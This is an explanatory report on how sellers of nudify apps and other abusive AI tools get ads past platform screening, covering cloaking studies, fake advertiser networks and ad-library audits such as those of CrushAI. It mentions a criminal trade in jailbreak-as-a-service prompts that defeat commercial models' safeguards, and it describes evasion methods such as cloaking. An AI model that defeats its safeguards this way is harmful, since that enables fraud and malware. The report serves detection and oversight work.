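# How sellers of harmful AI tools get their advertising past automated screening

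## How ads are screened and who tries to get past the screening

Companies such as Google, TikTok and Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram) sell much of their advertising through self-service systems. An advertiser uploads an ad and picks an audience and a budget, and the platform starts showing the ad, often within a day. The platform checks the ad both before and after people see it, mostly with automated systems, in a process called ad review. Every large platform bans ads for some products, and sellers of counterfeits, illegal gambling and fake investments have long tried to get their ads past review.

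In the 2020s sellers of AI tools for abuse joined them. The most advertised of these tools are nudify apps, which make a fake nude or sexual image of a real person from an ordinary photo. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) notes that the victims are disproportionately women and girls. Many are still at school. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) cites a count of publicly reported incidents at 90 schools since 2023, involving more than 600 students.

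### One ad, from upload to archive

The Tech Transparency Project, a group that investigates large technology companies, describes one case in its July 2026 report *Meta’s Chinese Partner Behind Deluge of Nudify Ads*. Facebook and Instagram ads for an AI face-swapping app showed women in lingerie or very little clothing. The ads ran in the European Union and linked to the app's Google Play listing. They came from a Facebook page in a woman's name that had no followers and no content except a profile picture. Hundreds of other pages under the same name use that picture or give the same home town, which does not exist.

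When an advertiser submits an ad, Meta marks it "In review" while automated tools check it, usually within 24 hours, according to Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*. The tools check the creative (the ad's text, image or video), the audience the advertiser has chosen, and the landing page (the web page or app listing the ad links to). Meta also checks whether the advertiser's account, page or user profile has broken its rules.

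In this case, each check could have turned up some evidence, though perhaps not much. The creative showed lingerie, which proves little by itself because Meta's *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* standard lists revealing clothing among the material that advertisers should target only at adults. The landing page was a store listing with an all-ages rating, although at least six user reviews there complained of sexual images of children. The account was an empty page, and hundreds of others were nearly identical to it. The clearest violation, a one-click undressing tool, was inside the app, and Meta does not mention installing apps among its checks.

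People review only some ads. Meta uses manual review "in some instances". According to Google's *How automation is used in content moderation*, its AI removes clear violations and passes cases that depend on context to trained staff, whose decisions are then used to train the AI. A well-disguised ad can presumably get through, because if the software finds nothing odd, nobody reviews the ad and the model gets no corrected example to learn from unless a user reports the ad or a later check catches it.

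When Meta rejects an ad, the advertiser can ask for another review or edit the ad and submit it again as a new one. Honest advertisers need these options because automated tools make mistakes. A seller of a banned product can also use them to learn which versions fail.

An ad that passes screening starts to run, and Meta may check it again at any time. Meta removed many of the ads in this network, but the Tech Transparency Project could not tell whether it did so while they were running or after they had finished. If they had finished, the seller had already reached the whole audience it paid for. The app stayed in Google's store from December 2024 until late July 2026, and Meta told Bloomberg that it had banned the app.

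The ad's entry remains in the ad library, Meta's public, searchable archive of the ads it has run. For ads in the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to state who benefited from an ad and who paid for it. This requirement helped the investigators get further than an empty Facebook page, because the entries named a Chinese advertising agency as both advertiser and payer. Ads that Meta rejects before they run have no entry.

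### The tools on sale and the rules against them

Ding and colleagues sort the technologies behind AI-made intimate images into 11 categories, from training datasets to payment processors. They group advertising platforms with app stores, search engines and deepfake forums as places where people find the tools. Nudify apps require no technical skill, so their market is the general public, which ads on social networks reach cheaply.

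Other sellers offer chatbots for fraud or for writing malware. *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a survey of that trade at the end of 2025 by the security company Trend Micro, describes a market that had consolidated around "jailbreak-as-a-service". Most of these sellers have no model of their own and instead sell access to commercial models, along with prompts that defeat the models' safeguards. Trend Micro found this trade in underground services, which may be why most of the evidence about mainstream ad review concerns nudify apps.

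The platforms' rules are fairly clear. Meta's *Adult Sexual Exploitation* standard bans promoting or offering to make non-consensual intimate images through an app or service, even if the ad contains no such image, and Meta has since extended the ban to apps that fake a kiss. Google began enforcing a ban on ads for synthetic sexual content on May 30, 2024, as announced in its *Update to Inappropriate Content Policy (May 2024)* (2024). Under its *Sexually explicit content* policy, Google suspends violators without warning and permanently bars them from advertising, subject to appeal. TikTok refuses ads for services "such as AI Nudify Apps", a rule quoted in Daily AI News' *TikTok ran ads for AI apps that let users undress strangers*, a repost of a Business Insider story. The Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) notes that Apple and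 Google also prohibit nudify apps in their stores, but shows that the ban works poorly.

By 2024 Meta also had rules against the disguises themselves. Its *Circumventing Systems* rule forbids techniques that hide an ad's content or landing page. Its *Evading Enforcement* rule forbids running the same violating ad from several accounts, or opening new accounts after a restriction. So the sellers mostly depend on the platform failing to recognise them, rather than on a gap in the rules.

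### Four things a seller can disguise

The content of the ad itself is the easiest part for sellers to change. Meta acknowledged in its June 2025 announcement, *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps*, that some sellers use harmless-looking pictures to get past its nudity detector, and it has since built a detector for nudify ads that contain no nudity.

Some sellers show one landing page to reviewers and their crawlers and another to ordinary visitors, which is called cloaking. A reviewer catches this by visiting as an ordinary customer would. Other sellers register a new web address as soon as Meta blocks the old one, and a reviewer catches this by recognising the site behind the new address.

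The account can be fake, like the page with the fictitious home town. The obvious remedy is advertiser verification, or checking the real identity of whoever pays for an ad. Meta says it may require further verification from advertisers who behave suspiciously.

China blocks Facebook, so nearly all of Meta's Chinese advertising passes through eleven authorised resellers. These agencies place ads for clients through their own accounts, so a reviewer who looks up the advertiser may find a trusted Meta business partner instead of the app's developer. The Tech Transparency Project also cites Reuters reporting that Meta does not act immediately when its automated systems flag these resellers' ads. The Daily Herald reported that the agency in the July 2026 case said it complies with Meta's policies and has zero tolerance for such material. The agency later told the investigators that it had stopped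 accepting new ad accounts for nudify, face-swap and AI girlfriend services.

A seller can replace an ad, account or web address while keeping the rest, so removing single ads is a slow way to stop a business. Meta repeatedly removed ads for the nudify app CrushAI, but the company behind it kept trying to get around review, and in June 2025 Meta announced a lawsuit against the company in Hong Kong. In the same announcement, Meta said it had broken up four networks of accounts that had tried to run nudify ads that year and had shared more than 3,800 web addresses with other technology companies. Both measures rely on sellers rarely disguising everything at once. For example, a bland ad from a new account looks suspicious when forty other new accounts are running it.

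### Scoring a screener

An AI screener is a machine-learning model that judges ads. It typically estimates the probability that an ad breaks a rule and blocks the ad if that probability is above a set threshold. As an invented example with plausible proportions, suppose advertisers submit 100,000 ads, 500 of them for banned tools, and the platform can set its threshold at 0.9 or 0.5.

| | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.5 |
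|---|---|---|
| Violating ads blocked | 300 | 450 |
| Violating ads let through | 200 | 50 |
| Legitimate ads blocked | 100 | 1,990 |
| Legitimate ads let through | 99,400 | 97,510 |
| Recall | 60% | 90% |
| Precision | 75% | 18% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 2% |

Recall is the share of violating ads that the screener catches, which is 300 of 500 at the higher threshold. Precision is the share of flagged ads that are violations, 300 of 400. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate ads that the screener flags, 100 of 99,500.

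Lowering the threshold to 0.5 catches 50% more violations, but it also blocks 2% of legitimate ads. Because legitimate ads outnumber the others by 199 to 1, that 2% comes to 1,990 ads, or about four in five of all the ads blocked. Each one gives a paying customer a reason to complain, so a platform has a reason to keep the threshold high even if it has no sympathy for sellers of harmful AI tools.

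When a seller swaps a sexual picture for a bland one, the screener's estimated probability of a violation drops, so recall falls at the same threshold. The platform can restore recall by lowering the threshold, with the drawback shown in the right-hand column, or by giving the screener evidence the seller has not disguised, such as an account's links to accounts that Meta has already banned.

### Apps with an innocent use

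The table is based on the assumption that someone knows which 500 ads break the rules. This is often unclear for face-swapping and photo-editing apps, because the same software that puts a friend's face on a film poster can put it on a naked body.

Daffalla and colleagues measured how often face-swap apps can be used to make nude images. They searched Apple's and Google's stores for "face swap", collected 420 apps, and found 155 that worked on their devices and accepted two photos of the user's choosing. In each, they tried to place an AI-generated face on an AI-generated nude body, using four pairs of images that varied in sex and skin tone, and they paid for a subscription if the app required one. If an app returned a vague error, they repeated the swap with clothed images to check whether the app had refused or malfunctioned. Seventy percent of the apps had no safeguard, with rates of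 80% for Apple's store and 59% for Google's. Indicator, a news site that investigates online deception, gives the total as 109 apps in *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* and reports that another 16 refused only some of the attempts.

None of the 155 described itself as a nudify app. The listing that Indicator quotes as typical is about making your friends laugh.

Suppose a screener blocked ads for all 155 apps. Its precision is 70% if a violation means an app that will make a nude of anyone without resistance, but zero if it means an app whose description offers nudes. Meta's rule, which uses the words "promoting" and "offering to make", seems to fall between these definitions, and a plain face-swap ad for an app without a filter may not break it at all. The Tech Transparency Project counted by what apps can do, and included those that swap a face onto a body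 in a bikini. Another careful investigator using a different definition could report a very different total from the same ads.

Paywalls also make harmful apps harder to identify. The Tech Transparency Project tested only free features, so it would have missed a nudify function reserved for subscribers, as would an ad reviewer who read only the store listing. Daffalla and colleagues did pay, but they excluded 50 apps that offer only the developer's own template images, and explicit templates were the main attraction of some apps in the July 2026 ads.

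Other ads are borderline for different reasons. Indicator described dozens of Facebook and Instagram ads for a clothes-changing tool whose website had a prominent "Undress" button that put anyone into underwear. Some ads that promise nudes appear to lead to services that never deliver them, according to Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers*. Such an ad breaks Meta's rule because promoting the service is enough, but a tester who tried the app would find nothing wrong except that it produced no nudes.

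### Counting the ads that get through

Most people would want to know what share of violating ads pass review. This share equals one minus recall, and calculating it requires counts of both the violating ads the platform blocked and the ones it let through, which outsiders almost never have together.

Searches of ad libraries find only the ads that ran, not the ones that were blocked. One such search, Indicator's September 2026 audit *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, gives a minimum total because auditors can count only the ads they recognise. Researchers who crawl the web can detect cloaking by visiting a page as different kinds of visitor, but only on the pages they choose to visit. Researchers who buy test ads know what happened to each one, but they buy few, and their ads may not resemble those of experienced sellers.

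Internal company documents may include blocked ads, but outsiders see these documents only when someone leaks them or a court releases them. Even the company can only estimate the number of violations it missed, by checking a sample. When a platform tightens enforcement, a drop in visible ads may mean that sellers gave up, moved to another platform or hid better. In a laboratory test, researchers label every item, so they can calculate recall exactly, but only for that screener and those items. Theory can predict how sellers who adapt to screening will react to a new rule, but it doesn't provide counts.

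A platform could closely estimate how many ads for harmful AI tools get past its screening by having people open a random sample of the ads it approved, using ordinary phones and home connections and paying for subscriptions where necessary. The reviewers would first have to agree on whether a face-swap app without a filter counts as harmful.

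## Crawling studies of cloaked pages

When someone clicks an ad, their browser asks a server for the landing page, and the request includes information about the visitor. Servers routinely use this information for innocent reasons, such as sending a narrow layout to phones or French text to people in France. A seller who cloaks uses it to identify reviewers and their crawlers (programs that visit pages automatically). Researchers have measured cloaking since the mid-2000s by visiting the same address while posing as different kinds of visitor and comparing the pages they receive.

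### How a server sorts its visitors

A server can choose which page to show based on the visitor's network address (the number that identifies an internet connection), browser and context. Blocks of addresses have known owners, so a visit from a search company's network or a rented machine in a data centre looks different from a visit from somebody's home. Browser checks can reveal crawlers because honest ones identify themselves by name and simple ones fail to run the JavaScript programs that most pages contain. Context includes whether the visitor arrived by clicking the ad, which country they are in, and whether they have visited before.

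A reviewer therefore has to look like a customer in every way the server checks. Even a perfect imitation of a phone browser fails if the connection comes from an IP address on the seller's list of reviewers.

*Cloak of Visibility* (2016), by Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, most of them at Google, is the founding study of how sellers use cloaking. They searched underground forums for the most discussed cloaking software, obtained ten packages costing between $167 and $13,188, and reverse-engineered them. One list of IP addresses to turn away had more than 50 million entries, including those of 30 security companies and the entire address ranges of some universities.

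The packages were similar, which helps screeners. The six most advanced all checked the visitor's IP address, the browser's declared name and the page the visitor had come from, and most of the other features appeared in more than one package. Academic research on recognising individual browsers was already well ahead of these checks. The researchers suggested that developers had no reason to adopt it while cruder checks worked, and expected more elaborate checks once screeners caught up.

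### Comparing eleven views of the same page

Invernizzi and colleagues then built a crawler to defeat these checks. It visited each address under 11 profiles, each a combination of browser, network and behaviour. Three profiles identified themselves as Google's search crawler and connected from Google's own network. Six connected from a commercial cloud, some as full browsers and some as bare programs. Two imitated customers, one at a desktop computer on a home connection and one with a phone on a mobile network. The full browsers also clicked on the largest element of the page, because some servers show the real offer only after the visitor interacts with the page. Each profile visited each address three times, and the whole study took more than 7 million fetches.

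On every fetch, the crawler saved the page's code and a log of its network requests, plus a screenshot if it used a full browser. The study compared all 55 pairs of the 11 profiles, measuring differences in visible text, code, screenshots, images, page structure, apparent topics, and the chain of network requests, including any redirects to other addresses.

The text comparison had to tolerate small edits, so the study cut each text into overlapping runs of four characters and compressed them into a 64-bit fingerprint, using a method that gives similar texts similar fingerprints. The number of bits that differ roughly measures how much the texts differ.

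For images, page structure and network requests they used the Jaccard distance, which compares two sets of items:

distance = 1 − (items in both copies) / (items in either copy)

Suppose the crawler's copy of a page contains images of a logo, a beach and a phone. The customer's copy contains the logo, the phone, and a "before" and an "after" picture. Two images appear in both copies and five appear in at least one, so the distance is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Identical copies have a distance of 0, and copies with no images in common have a distance of 1.

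On its own, a distance of 0.6 proves little, because a news site with rotating ads might differ that much between two visits a minute apart. The study therefore divided the distance between profiles by the average distance among the three fetches from the same profile. If the page in the example usually changes by 0.5 between visits from the same profile, the ratio is 1.2 and the difference looks like ordinary variation. If it usually changes by 0.05, the ratio is 12.

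A classifier made of many decision trees used all these measurements, together with a few facts about the address as a whole, such as how many different domains the 33 visits ended on. The 94,946 labelled addresses used to train and test it included 75,079 from a random sample of popular websites, assumed to be honest, and 19,867 shops for counterfeit luxury goods that other researchers had caught hiding from Google's crawler. In each of ten rounds, the classifier was trained on nine tenths of the addresses and tested on the rest, so that every address was tested once.

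The classifier was right 95.5% of the time. It wrongly flagged 0.9% of the uncloaked sites and caught 82.0% of the cloaked ones. The 95.5% slightly overstates its performance, since a classifier that labeled every address uncloaked would have been right 79% of the time on the same set.

Some of the classifier's apparent errors were mistakes in the labels. A manual check of a sample of errors showed that some of the counterfeit shops did not cloak at all and others had gone offline. Some of the sites labeled honest carried cloaked ads, probably without their owners' knowledge. The classifier was therefore probably somewhat more accurate than its scores indicated, at least on this kind of page.

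They then ran it on unlabeled addresses. Of 115,071 Google search results for luxury brands, 11.7% cloaked against Google's crawler. Of 20,506 addresses from Google ads shown to phone users for weight-loss products and popular mobile software, 4.9% did. Google had presumably already removed the cloaked ads it had caught, so the 4.9% would include only those it had missed. The researchers did not track how long those ads lasted.

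In 60.6% of the cloaked ads, the server changed the page's content without redirecting the visitor, compared with 22.0% of the cloaked search results. Most earlier detectors checked whether visitors ended up at different addresses, so they would miss a majority of the cloaked ads in this sample.

Retraining the classifier without certain profiles also gave an estimate of which imitation mattered most. About half of the cloaked ads (49.6%) showed their hidden pages only to a visitor that ran JavaScript. For 20.7% the deciding factor was whether the visitor appeared to be Google, and for 18.0% it was whether the visitor clicked. A platform can easily run JavaScript and click, but visiting from addresses that nobody associates with it takes more effort.

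### What a flag is worth when cloaking is rare

A false positive rate of 0.9% sounds negligible, but false alarms can outnumber real cases when violations are rare, as in the earlier threshold example. Precision depends on three numbers:

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

where r is recall, f is the false positive rate and p is the share of all pages that cloak. The table applies the classifier's recall of 82.0% and false positive rate of 0.9% to its own labelled set, then to the 20,506 ads if 4.9% of them cloak, and finally to the same number of ads if only 0.1% do. The 0.1% is purely illustrative.

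| | Labelled set | Ads, 4.9% cloaked | Ads, 0.1% cloaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses | 94,946 | 20,506 | 20,506 |
| Cloaked | 19,867 | 1,005 | 21 |
| Cloaked and flagged | 16,291 | 824 | 17 |
| Honest but flagged | 676 | 176 | 184 |
| Precision | 96% | 82% | 8% |

At a prevalence of 4.9%, about one flag in six is a mistake, which a platform could tolerate if a person reviewed each flagged ad before blocking it. At 0.1%, eleven of every twelve flags from the same classifier are mistakes, because honest ads produce about as many false alarms (184 instead of 176) but there are hardly any real cases to catch.

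The same arithmetic affects the cloaking rates that crawling studies report. In the middle column, the classifier flags 1,000 ads, or 4.9% of the total. This is close to the true rate because the number of false alarms happens to nearly match the number of cloaked ads it misses. In the right-hand column, it flags 201 ads, or 1.0%, which is ten times the true rate. A study that ran this classifier on almost entirely honest ads and published the share flagged would report about 1% cloaking, however much lower the true rate was. This is a good reason to distrust very low prevalence figures that nobody has checked by hand.

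The table also applies error rates measured on counterfeit shops and popular websites to ads for weight-loss pills, though nobody has shown that the rates carry over. The problem is worse for harmful AI tools, because a platform starting from scratch would have few labelled examples of their cloaked pages. Invernizzi and colleagues tried a version that needs no labels and groups addresses by how much their copies differ. It caught 61.1% of the cloaked pages and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the honest ones. If 4.9% of pages were cloaked, its precision would be about 25%.

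### Why the measured rates differ

A year later, Duan, Wang and Lee (2017) reported a far lower rate in *Cloaker Catcher*. They searched Google for abuse-related terms, such as those about gambling or restricted medicines, and visited the sites behind the ads. Of 2,219 sites, 7 (0.32%) were cloaking. For ordinary popular search terms, 17 of 25,209 sites (0.07%) were. Most of the cloaking sites sold illegal services, which the paper took to include drugs and ghostwritten essays.

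The comparison worked much as in the earlier study. The researchers visited each site once as a Windows desktop user and six times under the name of Google's ad-checking crawler. They used the six crawler copies to estimate how much the site normally changes, and flagged the user's copy if it fell well outside that range. On labelled sites, the method caught 97.1% of the cloaking with 0.3% false positives. At that rate, the 25,209 sites would produce up to 76 false alarms, against 17 real cases, so it was important that the researchers inspected flagged sites by hand before counting them.

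Invernizzi and colleagues' figure for ads is about fifteen times higher than Duan and colleagues', but both could be correct. Duan and colleagues used the crawler's name but did not connect from Google's addresses. A server that checks addresses would have treated all seven visits as coming from customers and sent the real page each time, so the copies would have matched. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed such sites. This probably explains only part of the gap, because Google's name and address together were decisive for about a fifth of the cloaked ads in the 2016 study. The desktop profile would also have missed servers that show the real offer only to phones, which was the case for 8.5% of those ads.

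The choice of search words probably matters more. Invernizzi and colleagues cite earlier research on search results in which 2.2% of results for trending words were cloaked, compared with 61% for phrases naming a prescription drug, a dose and a country. Cloaking is concentrated in particular trades, so researchers who mix those trades with others will find a lower rate. The 2016 ads came from two lines of business that people in the field already knew to be bad, while the 2017 words covered half a dozen broad categories and many honest advertisers bid on them.

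Chance also plays some part, since seven cases is a small number. The true rate in that population could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.13% to 0.65%, still far below 4.9%.

In *Where are you taking me?*, Szurdi, Luo and colleagues (2021) measured how many malicious pages a crawler misses if it always presents itself as the same kind of visitor. Their system, ODIN, made 874,494 fetches between June and August 2019. It started from four kinds of site that often redirect visitors to shady advertisers: misspelled versions of popular addresses, pirate film sites, link shorteners that earn money from ads, and illicit pharmacies. The main experiment used six profiles, including a desktop browser, a simulated phone, a real phone and a crawler identifying itself as Google's.

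Together the six profiles found 81% more malicious pages than the most successful one did alone, so that profile found about 55% of what all six found. This limits the recall of any screener that always visits the same way, however well it judges the pages it receives. Some of the gain may come from making six visits instead of one. These redirects go through brokers who sell each visit to an advertiser, so a second visit with the same profile might also have reached a different page.

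Still, only 0.42% of the pages served to the supposed Google crawler were malicious, compared with 2.27% for the plain desktop browser and 3.51% for the imitation phone. Hiding from reviewers doesn't account for all of the difference. Phone users got fake prize surveys and desktop users got fake technical support, presumably because those frauds work better on those devices. A screener who finds that two visitors see different pages can't always tell whether the server is avoiding reviewers or targeting customers, but this hardly matters for ad review if one of the pages breaks the rules.

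A separate experiment compared a crawler that always used one network address with one that rotated through 240. The single-address crawler received about half as many malicious pages, evidently because servers had detected its repeated visits and begun sending it to harmless pages. A platform that rechecks running ads from the same few addresses may therefore find fewer malicious pages over time, even though customers still see the same ones.

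ODIN's 81% measures how much a single viewpoint misses among sites known to be prone to misbehaviour, while the 2016 study's 4.9% measures how common cloaking was among ads in two high-risk categories on a mainstream platform. The two figures are therefore not interchangeable.

### What has changed since 2016

In 2016, a site that treated Google's crawler differently from a browser was a little suspicious for that reason alone. The biggest change since then is that many ordinary sites now turn automated visitors away, partly to keep out companies that collect text for training AI. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) measured this in October 2026 on 4,705 of the most visited sites. It compared an ordinary browser with 15 other declared identities, changing little except the name in the request. Sites refused a visitor calling itself ChatGPT's page reader 21.2%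 of the time, and one calling itself Google's crawler 21.6% of the time.

Most of these refusals come from a few companies that block unwanted traffic to websites. Two of them protect 49% of the sites and account for 75% of the refusals. Invernizzi and colleagues had already encountered the problem on a small scale, when their classifier mistook one of these companies' "checking your browser" screens for a malicious page. A researcher who repeated the 2017 method today, using a crawler that identified itself as Google's but had no Google IP address, would get an error page from about one in five legitimate sites.

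Real crawlers are refused much less often. Chen and colleagues asked Anthropic's page-fetching service, which connects from addresses the company publishes, to open 180 pages that had refused their imitation of it. The service received 77% of them. Google's crawler would presumably be treated similarly, so independent researchers are now worse placed than platforms to see what a platform's crawler receives.

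The method of correcting for natural change has improved. Chen and colleagues measure text differences with the same Jaccard distance, applied to runs of five words. In every round, they fetch each page three times as an ordinary browser, making one of those visits at a random point among the visits under other identities. Any difference that this extra browser visit produces must be noise, so they set their thresholds to let it trigger a flag on at most about 1% of sites. This calibration reduced the share of sites flagged by chance from 7.2% to 0.9%, and the method still found 97% of the differences they had planted on test pages.

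They also revisited every flagged page four or five days later. About 90% of the pages altered for AI identities were still altered, but only 5 of the 41 false alarms recurred. At those rates, a second round of visits would keep about 15 of the 17 real cases and 22 of the 184 false ones in the 0.1% column of the table above, raising precision from 8% to about 40%. It might confirm a smaller share of real cloaked ads, though, because sellers may have moved them to new addresses by then.

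Help Net Security's *Scareware ads keep running on Google's transparency tool, even after they're reported* describes a study of nearly 200,000 ads in Google's public archive. Roongta, one of the researchers, told the site that the addresses behind the ads change often and use a variety of registrars, so a list of blocked domains would need constant updating. The team paid under $19 in computing time for a language model to label the ads. Visiting the pages behind them while posing as dozens of different visitors still isn't cheap, and a crawl goes out of date as soon as the seller changes address.

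Screeners have also begun to use language models when they visit pages. *PhishParrot* (2025) describes a crawler for phishing sites (pages that steal passwords) that uses a language model to adapt its visiting profile to current attacks, whereas earlier systems used a fixed set of profiles. The crawler addresses the same weakness that ODIN exposed. Good detectors lose accuracy when they keep visiting from the same or known analysis environments, because they never receive the page they need to judge.

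Sorting now also happens inside apps, which web crawlers can't reach. *When Ad Networks Misbehave* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines full-screen ads that appear when someone opens an Android app in China. Some of these ads treat the slightest movement of the phone as a deliberate shake and open the advertiser's page, and the ad network bills the advertiser for a click. In one Wi-Fi app with a reported 520 million monthly users, the ads opened by themselves on a real phone lying on a table. When the same app ran in an emulator (software that imitates a phone), the ads did not appear.

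In response, the study used an emulator that copies the characteristics of real phones, adds a plausible usage history written by a language model, and simulates small movements. Running 31,823 apps on it for 24 hours revealed the behaviour in 1.70% to 4.96% of them, depending on the app store. Security experts took apart 100 of the flagged apps by hand and confirmed the behaviour in all of them.

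The victims here are advertisers and the culprits are ad networks, so these percentages don't measure how many ads for banned products get past review. The study is relevant because it shows what is now needed to observe the behaviour. In 2016, researchers had to make only their browser, network connection and click look like a real user's. Ten years later, this study's researchers also needed a phone that appeared to have an owner. A platform that tests apps only in ordinary emulators may therefore miss what those apps do on users' phones.

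### One crawler, 52,946 search ads

The closest recent study of ads on a mainstream platform is Dekker's (2025) master's thesis, *Exploring Malvertising Driven by Brand Impersonation in Search Engine Ads*. Dekker collected 52,946 Google search ads over 24 days in October and November 2024. The crawler searched for 605 brand names, alone and with words such as "login" or "support", recorded the ads, and followed each one to its landing page.

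Dekker's six automatic rules flagged 4,160 of the ads, or 7.9%. They flagged 3,781 of these for a marketing trick in which a middleman advertises on a brand's name and collects a commission from the brand for customers who were already on their way to it, so 7.9% is not a cloaking rate. Only 77 ads, or 0.15%, displayed one web domain and led to another, and Dekker judged a few of those to be false alarms.

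In one campaign he could confirm cloaking from the logs. The ad showed the genuine address of a marketplace for video-game items, but the server sent the crawler sometimes to the genuine site and sometimes to a copy that stole passwords. He used a single crawler profile, so he caught the cloaking only because the server did not always recognise the crawler. A server that recognised it every time would have left no trace in the data, so the collection could contain considerably more cloaked ads than he could show. All visits came through a commercial privacy service in Seattle, and the 2016 study had found the addresses of such services on one of the lists that sellers use to turn visitors away.

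The study also found 18 ads in which scammers had made a company's own website display a fraudulent support number. Comparing views would not reveal this, because every visitor would have seen the same page at the company's real address.

Dekker also found that 11 of the 12 advertisers with mismatched addresses had passed Google's identity check. He found online groups offering to rent out verified accounts, including some that had repeatedly placed ads he had flagged. An advertiser who combines cloaking with a rented account shows the crawler a harmless page and still appears legitimate to anyone who checks the account.

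Ad networks see more cloaking than outside researchers do, but they publish little about it. PropellerAds, an ad network, says cloaking caused most of its advertiser suspensions in 2025, according to CMOtech Asia's *Cloaking drives surge in PropellerAds ad safety blocks* (2026). This excludes advertisers whose cloaking the network didn't detect.

### Nudify ads and the missing crawl

None of these studies sampled nudify ads specifically. The 4.9% figure comes from weight-loss products and mobile software a decade ago and cannot be reliably converted into a rate for AI tools.

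The cloaking rate for nudify ads could be higher or lower. The owner of a website that openly offers to undress people in photos has a strong reason to cloak. But some nudify ads lead to an app store, as in the July 2026 case. The store serves that page, so the seller can't show reviewers a different one, and all eleven profiles would fetch the same listing.

For ads that lead to the seller's own website, the crawl would be quite feasible. Indicator counted at least 11,000 nudify ads on Meta's platforms in its 2026 audit. If each had its own address, fetching every address 33 times would take 363,000 fetches, less than half the number ODIN made in one summer. The researchers would have to visit while the ads were running, before the addresses changed. They would also lack the most useful of the 11 views, the one from the platform's own network. Invernizzi and colleagues had an agreement to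 connect from Google's network, so they could compare a customer's page with the page that Google's crawler received. Only Meta can make the same comparison for its own crawler.

Both the 2016 and 2017 papers suggest comparing what the crawler saw with what customers' own browsers receive. The cloaking server can't single out these checks because the visits come from real customers. Duan and colleagues built a browser extension that, when someone clicks a search result or ad, fetches a compact summary of what the crawler saw and checks it against the page on the screen, without sending that page anywhere. Invernizzi and colleagues considered having browsers report mismatches to the platform anonymously, but noted that dishonest users could send false reports to get a competitor removed.

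The idea suits fraud better than nudify apps. Someone about to lose money to a fake shop wants the warning, but someone looking for a nudify app wants what the page is selling, and the person the app harms never visits the page. A reporting system that ran by default for everyone who clicks an ad might still work, since it wouldn't depend on the customer's cooperation. One that people had to install would miss most of these customers' visits.

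## Audits of public ad libraries

Journalists and watchdog groups find ads by searching a platform's ad library, whereas crawling studies start from a list of web addresses. Most of what the public knows about nudify advertising comes from the journalists' and watchdog groups' counts. Nearly all of these audits concern Meta, probably in part because its library is easier to search by keyword than Google's. Reuters noted this difference in a December 2025 investigation, which the insurance trade site Carrier Management republished. The shortage of similar counts for Google and TikTok is therefore weak evidence that they run fewer nudify ads.

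### From one ad to a network

An auditor usually starts by searching for terms or web addresses from known ads. Each result shows the ad, the dates it ran, the Facebook page that ran it and the site or app it promotes. For ads in some regions, the entry also names the advertiser and who paid for the ad.

The auditor then uses these details to find related ads. Indicator's counts group ads by the website or app they promote, while the Tech Transparency Project grouped them by payer in its July 2026 audit. Its researchers came across several sexually explicit ads for AI apps, saw that the entries listed the same Chinese agency as payer, and then collected 210 Facebook pages whose ads in the European Union also listed it. A payer's name can connect pages that have nothing else in common, such as one in this network that described itself as a tempura restaurant.

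The researchers then tested the product by installing one app on an Android phone. They used a virtual private network to appear to be in the Netherlands, because the ads had run in the European Union. Some of the apps blocked screenshots, so the researchers filmed the screen with a second device.

How the tester reaches the app also matters. In November 2026 AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates large platforms, found apps that hid their sexual deepfake functions from people who opened them directly but showed them to people who arrived from a Facebook or Instagram ad. Several US senators described the finding in a letter to Meta (Office of Senator Wyden, 2026). Because of this cloaking inside the app, an auditor who installs it from the store without clicking the ad may see only the harmless version and wrongly clear the ad.

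Finally, the auditor records which ads Meta has removed. The library often keeps an entry for a removed ad, with a notice naming the rule it broke.

### The CrushAI campaign

CrushAI, also sold as Crushmate, was the first nudify advertiser that outsiders documented in detail. Alexios Mantzarlis, who later reported for Indicator, described its ads in his newsletter in January 2025, and the technology news site 404 Media covered them the same day. According to 404 Media's *Instagram Ads Send This Nudify Site 90 Percent of Its Traffic*, the ads had been running since at least early September 2024. Most of the recent ads used a video that a woman had posted online to show how to pause on any frame and make a nude image of her.

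The traffic analysis company Similarweb estimated that three of the seller's web domains had about 240,000 visitors in total, 90% of them from Facebook or Instagram. Senator Dick Durbin gave more exact figures in a letter to Meta, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). Four domains received 263,119 visits in December 2024, including 237,420 from the two platforms. Meta ran at least 8,010 ads for the service in the first two weeks of January.

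The 90% figure partly reflects how the seller worked. It covers domains that the ads linked to, and a domain set up to receive ad clicks will get most of its visits from ads. Many nudify services depend on ads much less. Indicator reported in January 2026 that the most popular ones often get their users from adult websites and content creators, and that the services it found advertising on Meta were typically smaller. Better ad review might therefore badly hurt a seller like CrushAI while barely affecting the largest services.

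Durbin described the evasion as a simple cycle. The seller created dozens of fake advertiser profiles, often with AI-generated photos, and sent people through several domains that all redirected to the same service. When Meta caught on, the seller started again. Meta removed the ads for three domains after Mantzarlis reported them, but about 230 of the same ads, now promoting a fourth domain, were still running when 404 Media published its story.

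*Meta's Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025), a later investigation by the group Bellingcat, lists at least 23 domains that used the Crushmate name, most of them registered on two days in April and July 2024. Sites under other names had identical home pages and the same Google Analytics tag, a code that site owners use to measure traffic. Almost all the registrations hid the owner's name, but one named the Hong Kong company that Meta was by then suing. That company had publicly registered 158 domains. One used the Crushmate name, and 28 others had almost the same layout and appeared to be nudify sites.

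Bellingcat also found a second Hong Kong company, which Apple's store had listed as the app's developer. The Digital Services Act requires Apple to show traders' contact details to users in the European Union, so Bellingcat checked the EU listing for another of that developer's apps. The address there matched the one on the first company's domain records. This is weak evidence of a link, because the address was a registered office provided by a licensed agent, and such agents in Hong Kong provide offices for many companies. The ownership records are stronger evidence, because the same two people owned both companies, with the 90% and 10% shares reversed.

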